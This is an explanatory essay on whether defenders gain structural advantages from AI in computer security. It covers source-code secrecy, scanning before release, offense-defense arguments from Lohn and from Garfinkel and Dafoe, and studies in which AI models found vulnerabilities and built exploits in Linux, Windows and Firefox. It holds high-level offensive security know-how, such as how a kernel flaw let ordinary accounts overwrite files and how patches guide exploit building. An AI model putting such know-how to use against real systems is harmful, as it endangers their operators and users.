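# Structural advantages defenders may gain from AI

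## Who defends, who attacks, and what makes an advantage structural

In computer security, a structural advantage is an edge that one side gets from its position, meaning what it owns, sees, controls or is allowed to do. For example, the company that writes a program can change it, and a hospital can look at every login on its own network. Such advantages are much older than AI, but they have drawn new attention because attackers and defenders can both now use AI models to read code, find flaws in it, and write attacks on those flaws or repairs for them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the ability that lets an attacker discover a flaw quickly also lets a defender find and fix it first. If everyone has the same tools, the argument goes, the side with the better position should get more out of them, and many people think that side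 is the defence.

In that argument, the defence is a single party, which it rarely is in practice. The history of one flaw shows this and introduces most of the vocabulary.

### The life of one flaw

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read and edit. Another program turns this text into a binary, the machine-readable form that most users receive. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, has public source code, so its vulnerabilities are unusually well documented. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces one of them through three separate changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the system.

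In 2011 a developer added an encryption routine that used its caller's memory as scratch space. Only the kernel called the routine, and nothing went wrong. In 2015 ordinary programs gained a way to call such routines and pass them files directly from memory without copying. A rewrite that year also made the routine write four bytes past the end of its output. This did no harm at first, because the file was in an area that the routine only read. Then, in 2017, a developer made the process faster by using one area for both reading and writing. Anyone with an ordinary account could now overwrite the in-memory copies of files they had no right to change, four bytes at a time. Those files included programs that run with full administrator powers. Im considers each change reasonable on its own, and nobody connected them for nine years.

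Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, suspected that this part of the kernel contained an undiscovered vulnerability. The firm's AI tool for scanning source code, Xint Code, got a hint of a few sentences and ran for about an hour. Copy Fail was its most serious finding. The team then had an exploit (working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do harm). It was 732 bytes of Python and gave full control of all four Linux distributions they tried. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit used to require scarce human skill. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites 2017 work by Ablon and Bogart, who put the average time from vulnerability to exploit at about three weeks.

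Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Within two days the developers were reviewing patches, and on 1 April they added the fix, which undid the 2017 speed-up, to the official code. But almost all users run packages from distributors such as Ubuntu or Red Hat instead, so each distributor had to release an updated package and each user had to install it. Theori published the flaw and the exploit on 29 April. According to *CVE-2026-31431* (Nandi, 2026), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed real attacks two days later. The agency set a patch deadline of 15 May.

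Remediation is everything between finding a vulnerability and removing it from running systems. The patch gap is the part of remediation between when outsiders can first see a fix and when users install it. For Copy Fail, the gap opened on 1 April rather than 29 April, because the fix was already in the public code and anyone reading it could in principle have worked out what it repaired. Users who could not wait for a patched package could run two commands to switch off the affected part of the kernel as a temporary measure.

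A flaw is a zero-day when attackers use it before a fix is available, and an n-day when they use it after the fix is out, against people who have not installed it. PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP, was a zero-day and then an n-day. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October 2026, four days before the PHP project released its fixes, and mass activity to shortly after the release. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that government agencies and media organisations were among those that responded, and that website operators around the world took services offline as a precaution. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI maintains frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If so, finding them first did not stop attackers from trying them before a fix was out.

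### Makers, operators and security providers

The people who could repair the Linux kernel were mostly not the people whose servers were at risk. A software maker is the company or project that writes a piece of software and can change its code. An operator is an organisation that runs software, usually written by others, on its own systems. A security provider is a firm that monitors or protects many operators and pools what it learns from them. Andrew Lohn (2025) similarly notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that an organisation under attack may buy antivirus software from one company and protection against floods of traffic from another, while its software makers issue the patches.

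These powers can be divided between a hospital and its supplier. Philips sells hospitals imaging and monitoring systems, several of which contained PHP. Under Philips' *Security Advisories* (2026), customers may change the software on its products, including by installing operating system security updates, only through procedures that Philips has validated and authorised. The hospital runs the workstation, can watch its traffic and can disconnect it from the network, but may not patch it on its own initiative. For some of its image-analysis workstations, Philips recommended deleting PHP because the product works without it. It told customers with the related IntelliSpace Portal to call a Philips engineer. Other Philips products are supplied only as software and run on a computer whose operating system belongs to the hospital, in which case the hospital has to patch the operating system itself.

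Philips makes products for the hospital but relies on PHP, which others write. A fix to PHP may therefore have to go through both PHP's developers and Philips before it reaches the hospital.

A defender's advantage also depends partly on who runs the software. In July 2026, H-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, described flaws in BeyondTrust, a remote-access tool used deep in hospital networks. According to its *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026), the maker updated its cloud customers automatically, while nearly 2,000 self-hosted copies remained exposed online. A fix was available for those copies too, but customers had to install it themselves.

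A security provider watching the hospital's network may recognise an attack because it saw the same one at another client last week, which neither the hospital nor Philips could do. But it cannot rewrite the scanner's software, and its alerts are of limited use if the hospital has nobody to act on them. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points to that last limit. It distinguishes between the money available for developing software securely and the money available for running it securely, since a small organisation can run even very well-defended software badly.

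Attackers are just as varied. Lohn groups them into states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated "hacktivists", thrill seekers and insiders. States have large teams and secret tools, while criminals mostly want money and can take it from whoever is easiest to rob. Insiders differ from the others because they attack from the defender's own position. A disgruntled employee with access to the code needs little technical skill to do damage. An outsider can sometimes gain part of that position too. The security company Trellix disclosed in 2026 that an intruder had reached some of its source code, according to what Philips told its customers. Positional advantages therefore go to whoever holds the position, usually but not always the defender.

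### Would it remain if both sides had the same model?

Defenders can also be ahead simply because they have better AI. An advantage that comes from having a stronger model than the other side is an access advantage, and it ends when the other side gets an equal one. A structural advantage would remain even if every attacker and every defender could use the same AI model.

The maker's power to change the code passes this test. An attacker with the same AI model as the maker might find the same flaw and could even write the same repair, but cannot put it into the version everyone installs. This largely holds for open-source software too. Although anyone may edit their own copy of Linux, the kernel's maintainers decide what enters the official one.

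Passing the test does not establish how much an advantage helps. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) pitted AI agents against each other, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the source code. In one round, the defender's patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions and were not independent trials, so they can't be used to estimate how often patches fail in general. The result is still a reason not to assume that a party that can rewrite its code will rewrite it well.

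Early access to a model is not a structural advantage. Under Project Glasswing, a small group of large US technology firms received Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, before others could use it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. Vulnerability disclosures by the firms with access more than doubled relative to the others, and they disclosed about 150% more high-impact vulnerabilities. Both groups were makers that had their own source code and could change it, so giving the other firms an equal model should close most of the gap. Access can also be revoked, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) stresses. Even a temporary lead can have lasting benefits, though, because the flaws a firm fixes during that time stay fixed.

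The test is not perfectly sharp, because two sides with the same model can still differ in money and computing power. A rich defender can run more copies of a model for longer, but so can a rich attacker, so wealth is not in itself a structural advantage of defence. The freedom to put powerful computers inside one's own network is. The test applies equally to attackers, who have structural advantages of their own that would also survive equal models.

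### Nine arguments for each side

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the most systematic attempt to set the two lists against each other. His review collected nine arguments for defensive advantage and nine for offensive advantage, and added 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had compiled. Lohn asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument at four levels of progress: the error-prone assistants available when he wrote in early 2025, AI that works reliably on its own, AI that matches the best human experts, and AI that surpasses all humans and is limited only by mathematics and physics. He did not judge whether the arguments were true. He calls his assessments preliminary, and they are based on structured brainstorming, not measurements.

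The nine defensive arguments are these:

- Defenders determine the terrain: they choose the software, connections and access rules that an attacker meets.
- Defence can be resilient, with backups and manual controls that cap the damage.
- Defenders can observe their own networks.
- Defenders can provision local resources, such as computing power, where the attack takes place.
- Attackers must penetrate every layer of defence.
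- There are more defenders than attackers, and they share what they learn.
- Attacks take time.
- Attacks risk escalation, from arrest to military retaliation.
- Attackers are illegitimate: apart from espionage by states, nearly everything they do is against the law.

AI matters most for terrain, observation, local resources and the pooling of knowledge among many defenders, because each gives a defender's AI something to use or act on that an attacker's AI lacks. AI threatens two other advantages, since faster attacks leave less time for warning and layered defences face more attempts. The last two arguments are about law and politics, and Lohn expects AI to have little direct effect on the illegitimacy of attack. AI could strengthen or weaken resilience. It can help an organisation spot risks it should not accept, but an organisation that replaces its staff and manual controls with AI has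 less to fall back on.

The list of nine leaves out the software maker's control of the source code and the chance to scan a program before release. Lohn discusses repairing code as part of hardening digital systems, but the literature behind the list is mostly about conflict over networks already in use. Golden Gate Institute, however, counts the period before release as a head start for defenders, provided they use the latest tools.

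The best-known argument for an attacker's advantage is that attackers need only one success. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, traces versions of it through decades of computer security writing, in which the attacker has to find one vulnerability and the defender has to deal with all of them. This argument is compatible with the claim that attackers must penetrate every layer. Suppose a network has three layers, each of which stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it, so that one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. An attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and with ten thousand attempts success is almost certain. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality would bring the chance of success with ten thousand attempts back down to about 63%.

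The calculation can overstate the attacker's chances because failed attempts may expose the attacker's methods, which helps the defence. It can also overstate the defender's chances because it treats attempts as independent, and they aren't if the attacker learns from each failure. Lohn has become more pessimistic on this second point. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his later view that layered defence is breaking down against adaptive attackers working at large scale.

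Attackers also choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose, and their targets are usually easy to find. Golden Gate Institute concludes that the fastest attackers can go after the slowest defenders, so an improvement in the average defender may not help much. Defenders must also keep their systems working. A bad patch can shut down a hospital just as an attack can, whereas an attacker whose tool crashes can often try again. Defenders have more bureaucracy, too. The last two arguments for an offensive advantage concern shared weaknesses. Developers repeat the same mistake in many programs, and many programs depend on a single component whose failure affects them all.

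Lohn finds no single answer to which side AI will help, partly because "help" has several meanings. If AI made all attack and defense activities much cheaper, defenders would save more because they spend more, but attackers could afford more attacks. Those attacks might lead to more stolen data but fewer or shorter takeovers of critical systems. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that attackers have historically had the structural advantage and that new AI capabilities may widen it. Healey thinks the better question is under what conditions each side leads.

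Lohn (2025) offers one such condition in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, the policy brief that accompanied the review. He expects AI to harden digital systems as long as new vulnerabilities are not discovered faster than defenders can deal with them. The balance would shift furthest towards offence, he writes, if AI became adept at finding new vulnerabilities or new methods of attack. An hour-long scan that found a nine-year-old flaw in Linux suggests that AI is already adept at finding vulnerabilities. The case for a defenders' advantage now depends on whether their position lets them find and repair such flaws before attackers can use them.

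## Having the source code when attackers do not

Makers can read their own source code, and attackers often cannot. This is probably the most intuitive of the claimed advantages, and the argument for it is short:

1. An AI model finds more flaws in a program when it has the source code than when it does not.
2. The maker has the source code and attackers do not.
3. If both sides use the same model, the maker will therefore find more flaws in its program than attackers will.

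The conclusion describes a structural advantage, since it assumes equal models, but the advantage is smaller than it seems. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which the maker finds 80 and an attacker finds 40. If the two searches are independent, about eight of the attacker's 40 are flaws the maker missed. That number would be lower if both sides' models tend to find the same flaws, and it could be zero. The maker's protection therefore depends on which flaws it finds as well as how many, and on fixing them.

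### What a binary leaves out

Programmers give variables names like "bytes_remaining" and write comments explaining why a check is there, to help other programmers understand the code. A processor needs neither, so the compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary, discards them. It also discards most of the structure. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists custom data types and class hierarchies among the losses, and adds that compilers rearrange what remains to make it run faster, for example by merging one function into another. Many different source texts can produce the same binary, so nobody can recover the original source from it with certainty.

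People who study binaries use a disassembler, which lists the processor's instructions, and a decompiler, which rebuilds something resembling source code from them. The result is hard to read. Where the source code refers to a named field in a record, the decompiled version often has only a number giving the field's distance from the start of the record. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three popular tools on 3,873 functions. The free tool Ghidra gave the field's name in 2% of such cases, and the best of the three, IDA Pro, in 14%.

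Software makers sometimes publish part of this information. Microsoft, for example, releases debug symbol files for Windows, which match addresses in the binary to function names. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) notes that even with symbols, an analyst must reconstruct the types, the layout of objects in memory and the flow of data between functions.

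Insiders also know things that the source code does not record. Developers know what a feature was for, which helps when the code works as written but the design is wrong. They know the build settings, which determine the protections that the compiler adds. These protections can matter a lot. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 20 programs that an AI agent had exploited and rebuilt them with standard protections switched on. The agent then exploited only two, though some of that drop came from luck in its search and from technical failures. Operators, rather than developers, usually know which systems matter most. A hospital using Philips's workstation, for example, knows which department would have to stop if the workstation failed.

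### How secret the code is

The second premise is true of some software and false of a great deal of it.

The makers of open-source software do not have exclusive access to its code. Theori, working outside the Linux project, found Copy Fail by reading the same code as the maintainers. Maintainers keep less to themselves, mainly their memory of why the code looks as it does and any bug reports they have not published. Mozilla, for example, restricts access to its security reports on the Firefox browser, although the fixes appear in a public repository. Reading the code also does not always help much. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that so many people have reviewed the compression library zlib that little remains to find that way. The OpenAI model in the title produced the same assessment and built a system to test the running code instead.

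Windows is the standard example of closed software that users receive as a binary. Attackers can analyze the binary on their own machines for as long as they like. Only the maker has the information that the compiler removed, and the value of this advantage depends on how well AI can analyze the binary without it. Most operators, such as hospitals, don't have the source code of the software they buy either. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that AI analysis of binaries could help these buyers check the software they run, though the buyers would still need the maker to fix it.

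A hosted service gives outsiders neither source code nor binary, though they can send it requests and study the responses. This is the most complete form of secrecy, but it covers only the code the maker wrote. PHP2Shell demonstrated that a web service built on PHP also contains code that anyone can read.

Finally, code can leak, as some of Trellix's did. A stolen copy lacks the maker's later changes, so how fast it loses value depends on how quickly the maker rewrites the code. The Copy Fail vulnerability survived in Linux for nine years, so a stolen copy of similar software could stay useful for a long time. An employee who attacks from inside can avoid this problem by using the current code.

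### The same model with and without source code

Testing the first premise requires giving the same model the same program in both forms. Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY*, using 329 known vulnerabilities from 55 open-source packages. They showed each of five models five functions from the same program, either as source code or as decompiled by Ghidra, and asked it to pick the vulnerable one. The other four were chosen because their code looked similar. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

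| Accuracy with a description of the flaw and its patch | Source code | Decompiled code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 | 79% | 52% |

Without the description, every model was close to guessing, scoring 26% to 27% on source code and 13% to 24% on decompiled code. Averaged over the tests with and without the description, the three frontier models scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower on decompiled code than on source code, and the two smaller models scored 18 to 20 points lower. Having the source code helped, but only modestly for the stronger models, and the description helped far more. The test measures whether a model can recognize a flaw that somebody has already described. A software maker looking for unknown flaws has no description, and these models, now several releases old, could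 barely do that harder task in either format.

Source code makes a larger difference for web applications. XBOW sells automated penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that look for weaknesses. To compare models, the company has its agents attack open-source applications with known vulnerabilities, with or without the source code. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that the OpenAI model of that name missed 10% of the vulnerabilities, against 40% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 did so well with the code that Ziegler considers that half of the benchmark finished. But GPT-5.5 without source code also beat GPT-5 with it. An attacker's access to a sufficiently better model could therefore outweigh the maker's structural advantage of having the code.

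*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the agents' performance fell more when they lost access to the running website than when they lost the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Attackers of a hosted service always have the running website, but the maker can also have the source code, and the agents did best with both. Ziegler adds that many real flaws never appear as obvious defects in the source code, because they come from configuration, deployment, or combinations of components that are safe separately. XBOW's business is testing live sites, so the finding favors its business. The applications were also open source, so a model tested "without source code" may have seen that code during training. If so, the tests understate how much secrecy would hinder an attacker.

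Evidence conflicts on whether better models need source code less. Liu and colleagues' results suggest they do, since frontier models lost less performance without it than small ones did. XBOW's results suggest the opposite. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6 without source code and 55% fewer with it, so the stronger model benefited more from the code. One plausible explanation is that a binary still contains the program's logic, which a good enough model can work out, whereas a website's responses contain only traces of it. If so, the protection from keeping source code secret would weaken faster for software that makers distribute than for services they host, but nobody has tested this directly.

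Supporters of the argument are most likely to cite a figure from the security company Aikido. Shah's *The cybersecurity doomerism around Mythos doesn't match what we see* draws on about 1,000 AI penetration tests. "Whitebox" tests, in which the agents had the source code, found seven times as many critical and high-severity issues as "greybox" tests, in which they had limited access. Brown's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* reports that each finding took 15 agent launches with source code and 31 without. The gap was about fivefold for broken access control, where users can reach things they should not, and threefold for faulty login logic. Some other kinds of flaw appeared only in whitebox tests.

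This does not show that makers have a sevenfold advantage. Aikido sells these tests, from $4,000 each, and Brown, who manages its product marketing, uses the numbers to persuade customers to share their code. The tests were commercial jobs, and there is no sign that the two groups of applications were alike. Customers who share their code may have larger or more flawed applications. Reading code can also reveal issues that an outsider could not trigger, which raises whitebox counts without making attackers worse off. The difference in cost is smaller. If lacking the code only doubles the cost of a finding, an attacker with money can pay the difference.

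Shah also asserts that, without enough context, the most advanced models do no better than lightweight open-source ones. GPT-5.5's results without source code are evidence against this, and the Windows tests below are stronger evidence.

### Exploits built from patches

In Anthropic's study *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview published security patches and asked it to build working exploits for the flaws the patches fixed. It built eight from 18 Firefox patches, where the source code is public, and eight from 21 Windows kernel patches, where it is not. These results seem at first to refute the premise that attackers are at a disadvantage without the source code.

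| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Form of the patch | Changes to the source code | Binaries from before and after, with a decompiled version and a list of changed functions |
| Other help | Component name and severity rating | Function names and Microsoft's public advisory |
| Goal | Run code outside the limits of the JavaScript engine | Turn an ordinary account into full control of the system |
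| Patches that led to a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Patches that led to a working exploit | 8 | 8 |

The success rate was 44% with source code and 38% without, but there were too few cases for the difference to be meaningful. Xiao and colleagues describe the Windows task as substantially harder because decompiled code lacks names, types and structure. These results show that source code is not indispensable.

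The argument's premise is weaker than that, however, and the study does not measure it. The Windows and Firefox tests involved different products, kinds of flaw and definitions of success. The Windows runs included an advisory describing the type of flaw, while the Firefox runs withheld the equivalent. Isolating the effect of source code would require giving the model the same Windows patches with Microsoft's source code, which outsiders do not have. Anthropic's weaker Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits on Firefox and none on Windows. This may be because it needed the source code more than the stronger model did, or because the Windows kernel is harder to exploit.

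A patch also points to where the flaw was, which is much of what a search through source code is meant to discover. Wijayadi and colleagues measured how much this helps. They compiled programs from 53 open-source projects, removed the symbols, and gave AI agents the versions from before and after a fix. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, found the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20. When they repeated 20 of the tasks without the repaired version, the share of flaws found fell from 90% to 55%, and the share exploited from 25% to 10%. Anthropic's results therefore mostly show the danger to people who have not installed a fix, rather than how well an attacker could find a flaw nobody has fixed. Even so, AI still found more than half of the flaws with neither source code nor patch.

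### Unknown flaws in closed software

An attacker without source code might first ask an AI model to reconstruct it. Kohli and colleagues tested such methods on 45,000 samples and found that they lose accuracy when the compiler has heavily optimised a program, do worse on chips common in small connected devices, and do much worse on languages other than C. A model may also write clean, convincing code that behaves differently from the original, so anyone who searches it for flaws may find some that do not exist and miss others that do. Older tools have trouble with decompiled code too. *VulDec* (2026) notes that flaw detectors built for source code tend to degrade or fail on it.

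The most successful agents can work from an imperfect reconstruction. They read the decompiled code, make a guess, and run the program to see whether it crashes as predicted. Lee and colleagues built an agent of this kind and found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows, for which Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards.

Kim and colleagues set a harder task, giving seven models the names of 12 Windows kernel components, a disassembler, a debugger and an isolated machine, but no source code, patch or hint. Across 204 runs, which cost $53,500 in model fees, the agents found 146 unknown flaws that still crashed a Windows version released nine months later. A crash is not an exploit, and many of the flaws looked minor. In the main comparison of models, about a quarter of the findings fell into the two most serious categories. The same comparison contradicts Shah's claim about lightweight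 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, while each of the three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and run) found between 13 and 19.

Part of the experiment nearly tests the first premise. When Kim and colleagues removed the debug symbols, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws in the same components. When they kept the symbols but removed the disassembler and decompiler, it found 67% fewer. Function names are only part of what source code contains, so the 37% drop supports the idea that the missing information matters, but it does not show how many more flaws Microsoft would find with the full source code. The 37% estimate is rough. It comes from a single set of runs without symbols, the plausible range is 4% to 54%, and the whole drop occurred in the components that handle file systems.

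Whether attackers can make up for missing source code with a larger budget seems to depend on the model. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. On the hard ones, the agents mapped the program's structure but failed to understand what it did, and extra budget turned few of these failures into successes. In Kim and colleagues' later test, xAI's Grok 4.7 likewise found only one new flaw in the last third of its budget, but GPT-6 Sol found 43 in its last third, nearly twice as many as in the middle third.

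The same data are relevant to the eight flaws that the maker missed in the example at the start. Kim and colleagues looked at 110 cases in which a model had found an unknown flaw. In 77 of them, another model had already examined the same function and never reported a flaw there. A maker that scans its code with one model should therefore expect attackers using a different one to find flaws it missed. Having the source code may reduce the number of such misses, but these tests can't show by how much.

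### Does more context win?

Source code is one part of a broader argument about context. In *Who Will AI Help More—Attackers or Defenders?*, Miessler (2023) argues that whoever can see the most of a target, and keep track of it all, will find its vulnerabilities fastest. The defender's AI could eventually have access to the organisation's applications, code, users, network and policies, while an attacker's AI would be limited to what is public or what it can discover by probing. Most of this context belongs to the organisations that run the software, so the advantage could extend to a hospital that has never seen its suppliers' code.

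Miessler expected attackers to lead first, because they could automate attacks at once while defenders still had to build AI systems that understood their organisations. He guessed that this lead would last three to five years against the fastest-moving defenders and longer against the rest. Counting from July 2023, the three to five years end between mid-2026 and mid-2028. The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the forecast in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier on Security, 2025). In September 2026 Miessler still thought attackers were ahead, and mainly blamed the bureaucracy defenders work within. This obstacle differs from the one he first described, and better models will not necessarily remove it.

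Several of Schneier's readers disagreed. One pointed out that the claim holds only if all other things are equal, which they are not. Another argued that no amount of context can compensate for how many more ways there are to break a system than to build it correctly. This is the stronger objection, because context improves a defender's search, but one missed flaw may still be enough for an attacker. A third reader thought that language models cannot handle context. That no longer looks right for single programs, since agents have found previously unknown flaws in a Windows component with almost 35,000 functions. But finding flaws in one program is weak evidence that a model can understand a whole company, which is a bigger task.

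Lahav, in *The End-State Fallacy*, accepts that defenders may do well in the long run but objects to assuming that the next few years will look the same. He thinks AI is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity. Shah thinks context favours defenders but concedes that the advantage may not be permanent, because AI will also make it easier for attackers to acquire context. He still expects that attackers will never match someone who has the actual code, credentials and business logic.

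Miessler expects defenders to gain the advantage only where an AI system with knowledge of the organisation is helping to defend it. He expects attackers to keep the advantage everywhere else.

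## Finding flaws before the software is released

Makers also have their code before anyone else. Weeks or months can pass between when a programmer writes a line and when users install it, and a flaw that the maker removes in that time never reaches an attacker. A flaw found after release is already on users' machines, and attackers can exploit it until the maker prepares a fix and each user installs it. Golden Gate Institute points out that a tool for finding vulnerabilities can therefore hurt defenders when used after release, by opening a window between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its patch.

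The head start is a structural advantage because an attacker with the same model can't scan closed software that the maker hasn't shipped. Open-source projects mostly work in public, so an attacker can read their code before it is released, but a flaw in it is of little use until somebody runs that version. The head start matters much only if AI review catches a large share of the flaws in new code, and if makers use it and act on the results before they ship. Its value also depends on what attackers can do with the flaws that remain.

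### Where AI review fits into development

An AI model can look for flaws at any stage of a large software project before release. Programmers submit their work as small changes. A colleague reads each change and automated tests run before it joins the project's shared code. Servers regularly compile the shared code into a new build, and volunteers try out test versions before the final release.

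Checking each change takes little work, since there is little new code to read and the author still remembers writing it. But a change can look harmless by itself, as each of the three behind Copy Fail did. To catch that flaw in 2017, a model would have had to follow the new code back into routines from 2011 and 2015. That is easier when the model scans a complete build, which it can also run to test a suspicion. Makers already do something similar with fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. A deep scan of the whole program just before shipping costs the most and delays the release if it finds anything serious, so a maker in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

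Whether a flaw is found before release also depends on which product is being released. When Philips builds PHP into a new hospital workstation, PHP has been public for years, but the workstation has not shipped. Philips could scan the version of PHP it plans to include. A flaw found then would not reach the hospital through that product, although websites running PHP would still have it.

### How many flaws an attacker keeps

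Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds a fraction a of them, and the defender independently finds and removes a fraction d. The attacker can use only the ones that the defender missed, so the expected number the attacker keeps is

N × a × (1 − d)

If both sides have the same model and make the same effort, a and d are equal. For a program with 1,000 flaws, that gives:

| Share that each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker keeps |
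|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | 9.9 |

The attacker does exactly as well when each side finds 99% of the flaws as when each finds 1%. In between, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help the defender. When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones. At 1%, the defender removes ten flaws but lowers the attacker's total only from 10 to 9.9. The overlap grows as both sides find more. At 99%, the attacker finds 990 flaws, but the defender has already removed about 980 of them.

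Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, derived this result in notation that uses each side's effort in place of a and d. They argue that it is one case of a wider pattern, in which growing investment on both sides favours offence first and defence later. A country gains little by walling off half its border, because an invader can walk around the wall, but a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as good. Progress in automated tools has the same effect as a rise in both sides' investment. Eric Rescorla had argued earlier that defenders gain little from hunting for flaws because attackers seldom rediscover the same ones. In the model, his argument holds for the cases at the top of the table but not for those at the bottom.

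Defenders in the bottom half of the table are still at risk, because an attacker may need only one flaw. With 1,000 flaws and equal searches, the expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses falls below one only when both sides find more than 99.9%. Thorough scanning makes attacks more work well before that point. To expect one flaw that still works, an attacker has to find two if the defender finds half of the flaws, and 100 if the defender finds 99%.

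### Overlap, timing and makers who don't scan

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two searches are independent, that no new flaws appear in the meantime, and that each hour of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. They report that the rise and fall still occurs under other reasonable assumptions, but the numbers can change a lot.

Independence is the least plausible of the three assumptions when both sides use the same model. If the defender has also found a share c of the flaws the attacker finds, the attacker keeps N × a × (1 − c). When each side finds half of the 1,000 flaws, raising c from 50% to 80% cuts what the attacker keeps from 250 flaws to 100. In the extreme case, the better search finds everything the worse one finds and more. An attacker with an equal model would then keep nothing, and an attacker with a better model would keep N × (a − d), so the outcome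 would depend only on who has the stronger model and not on any structural advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might well overlap more than human researchers do in the flaws they find, which would favour the defender. Real models fall some way short of complete overlap. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Windows, one model often missed a flaw that another had found in the same function. Attackers can also try to keep the overlap low by searching where the maker's tools do badly. But if the defender has found 99% of the flaws, the attacker can keep at most the remaining 1%, however well they choose where to search.

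Timing matters because the formula treats any flaw that both sides find as gone. That is true when the defender scans before release, but once software is in use, it is true only for users who have installed the fix. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 90% of them, a user who has installed every fix is exposed to 90 of the attacker's flaws, and a user who has installed none is exposed to all 900. Attackers can also study published fixes to learn about flaws they had missed, so users without the fixes may be exposed to as many as 990, the total the two sides have found between them. The gain from finding flaws before release is roughly the difference between 90 and 900 exposed flaws.

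If a maker does not scan its program, d is zero and the attacker keeps every flaw in the middle column of the table. As AI raises the share of flaws attackers find from 1% to 90%, the number they keep rises from 10 to 900, with no turning point after which it falls. Well-scanned programs also don't make up for a neglected one on the same network. A hospital might run ten programs with 1,000 flaws each. If attackers find 99% of the flaws in all ten, and nine of the makers also find 99% of their own but the tenth never scans, the attackers keep about 89 flaws across the nine scanned programs and 990 in the other one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can't show this because it treats everyone with an interest in fixing flaws as a single defender.

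### What AI found in Firefox

Mozilla has published an unusually detailed record of using AI to find flaws in its own code. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the work began at Anthropic, which wanted a harder test for its models and picked Firefox because people had already tested it so heavily. Anthropic first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce known flaws in old versions of the browser. It often could, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data, so Anthropic gave it the current version, starting with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs that websites send.

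After twenty minutes, the model found a "use after free", a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. While the researchers were validating and reporting it, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla asked the researchers to send everything in bulk, and they eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Over two weeks, the model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

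Mozilla had spent decades fuzzing and reviewing Firefox's code. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, it concluded that other widely used software probably contains a substantial backlog of flaws that AI can now find. Handling the reports still strained Mozilla. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead compared the effort to an incident response. According to the article, many open-source projects have far fewer people to call on.

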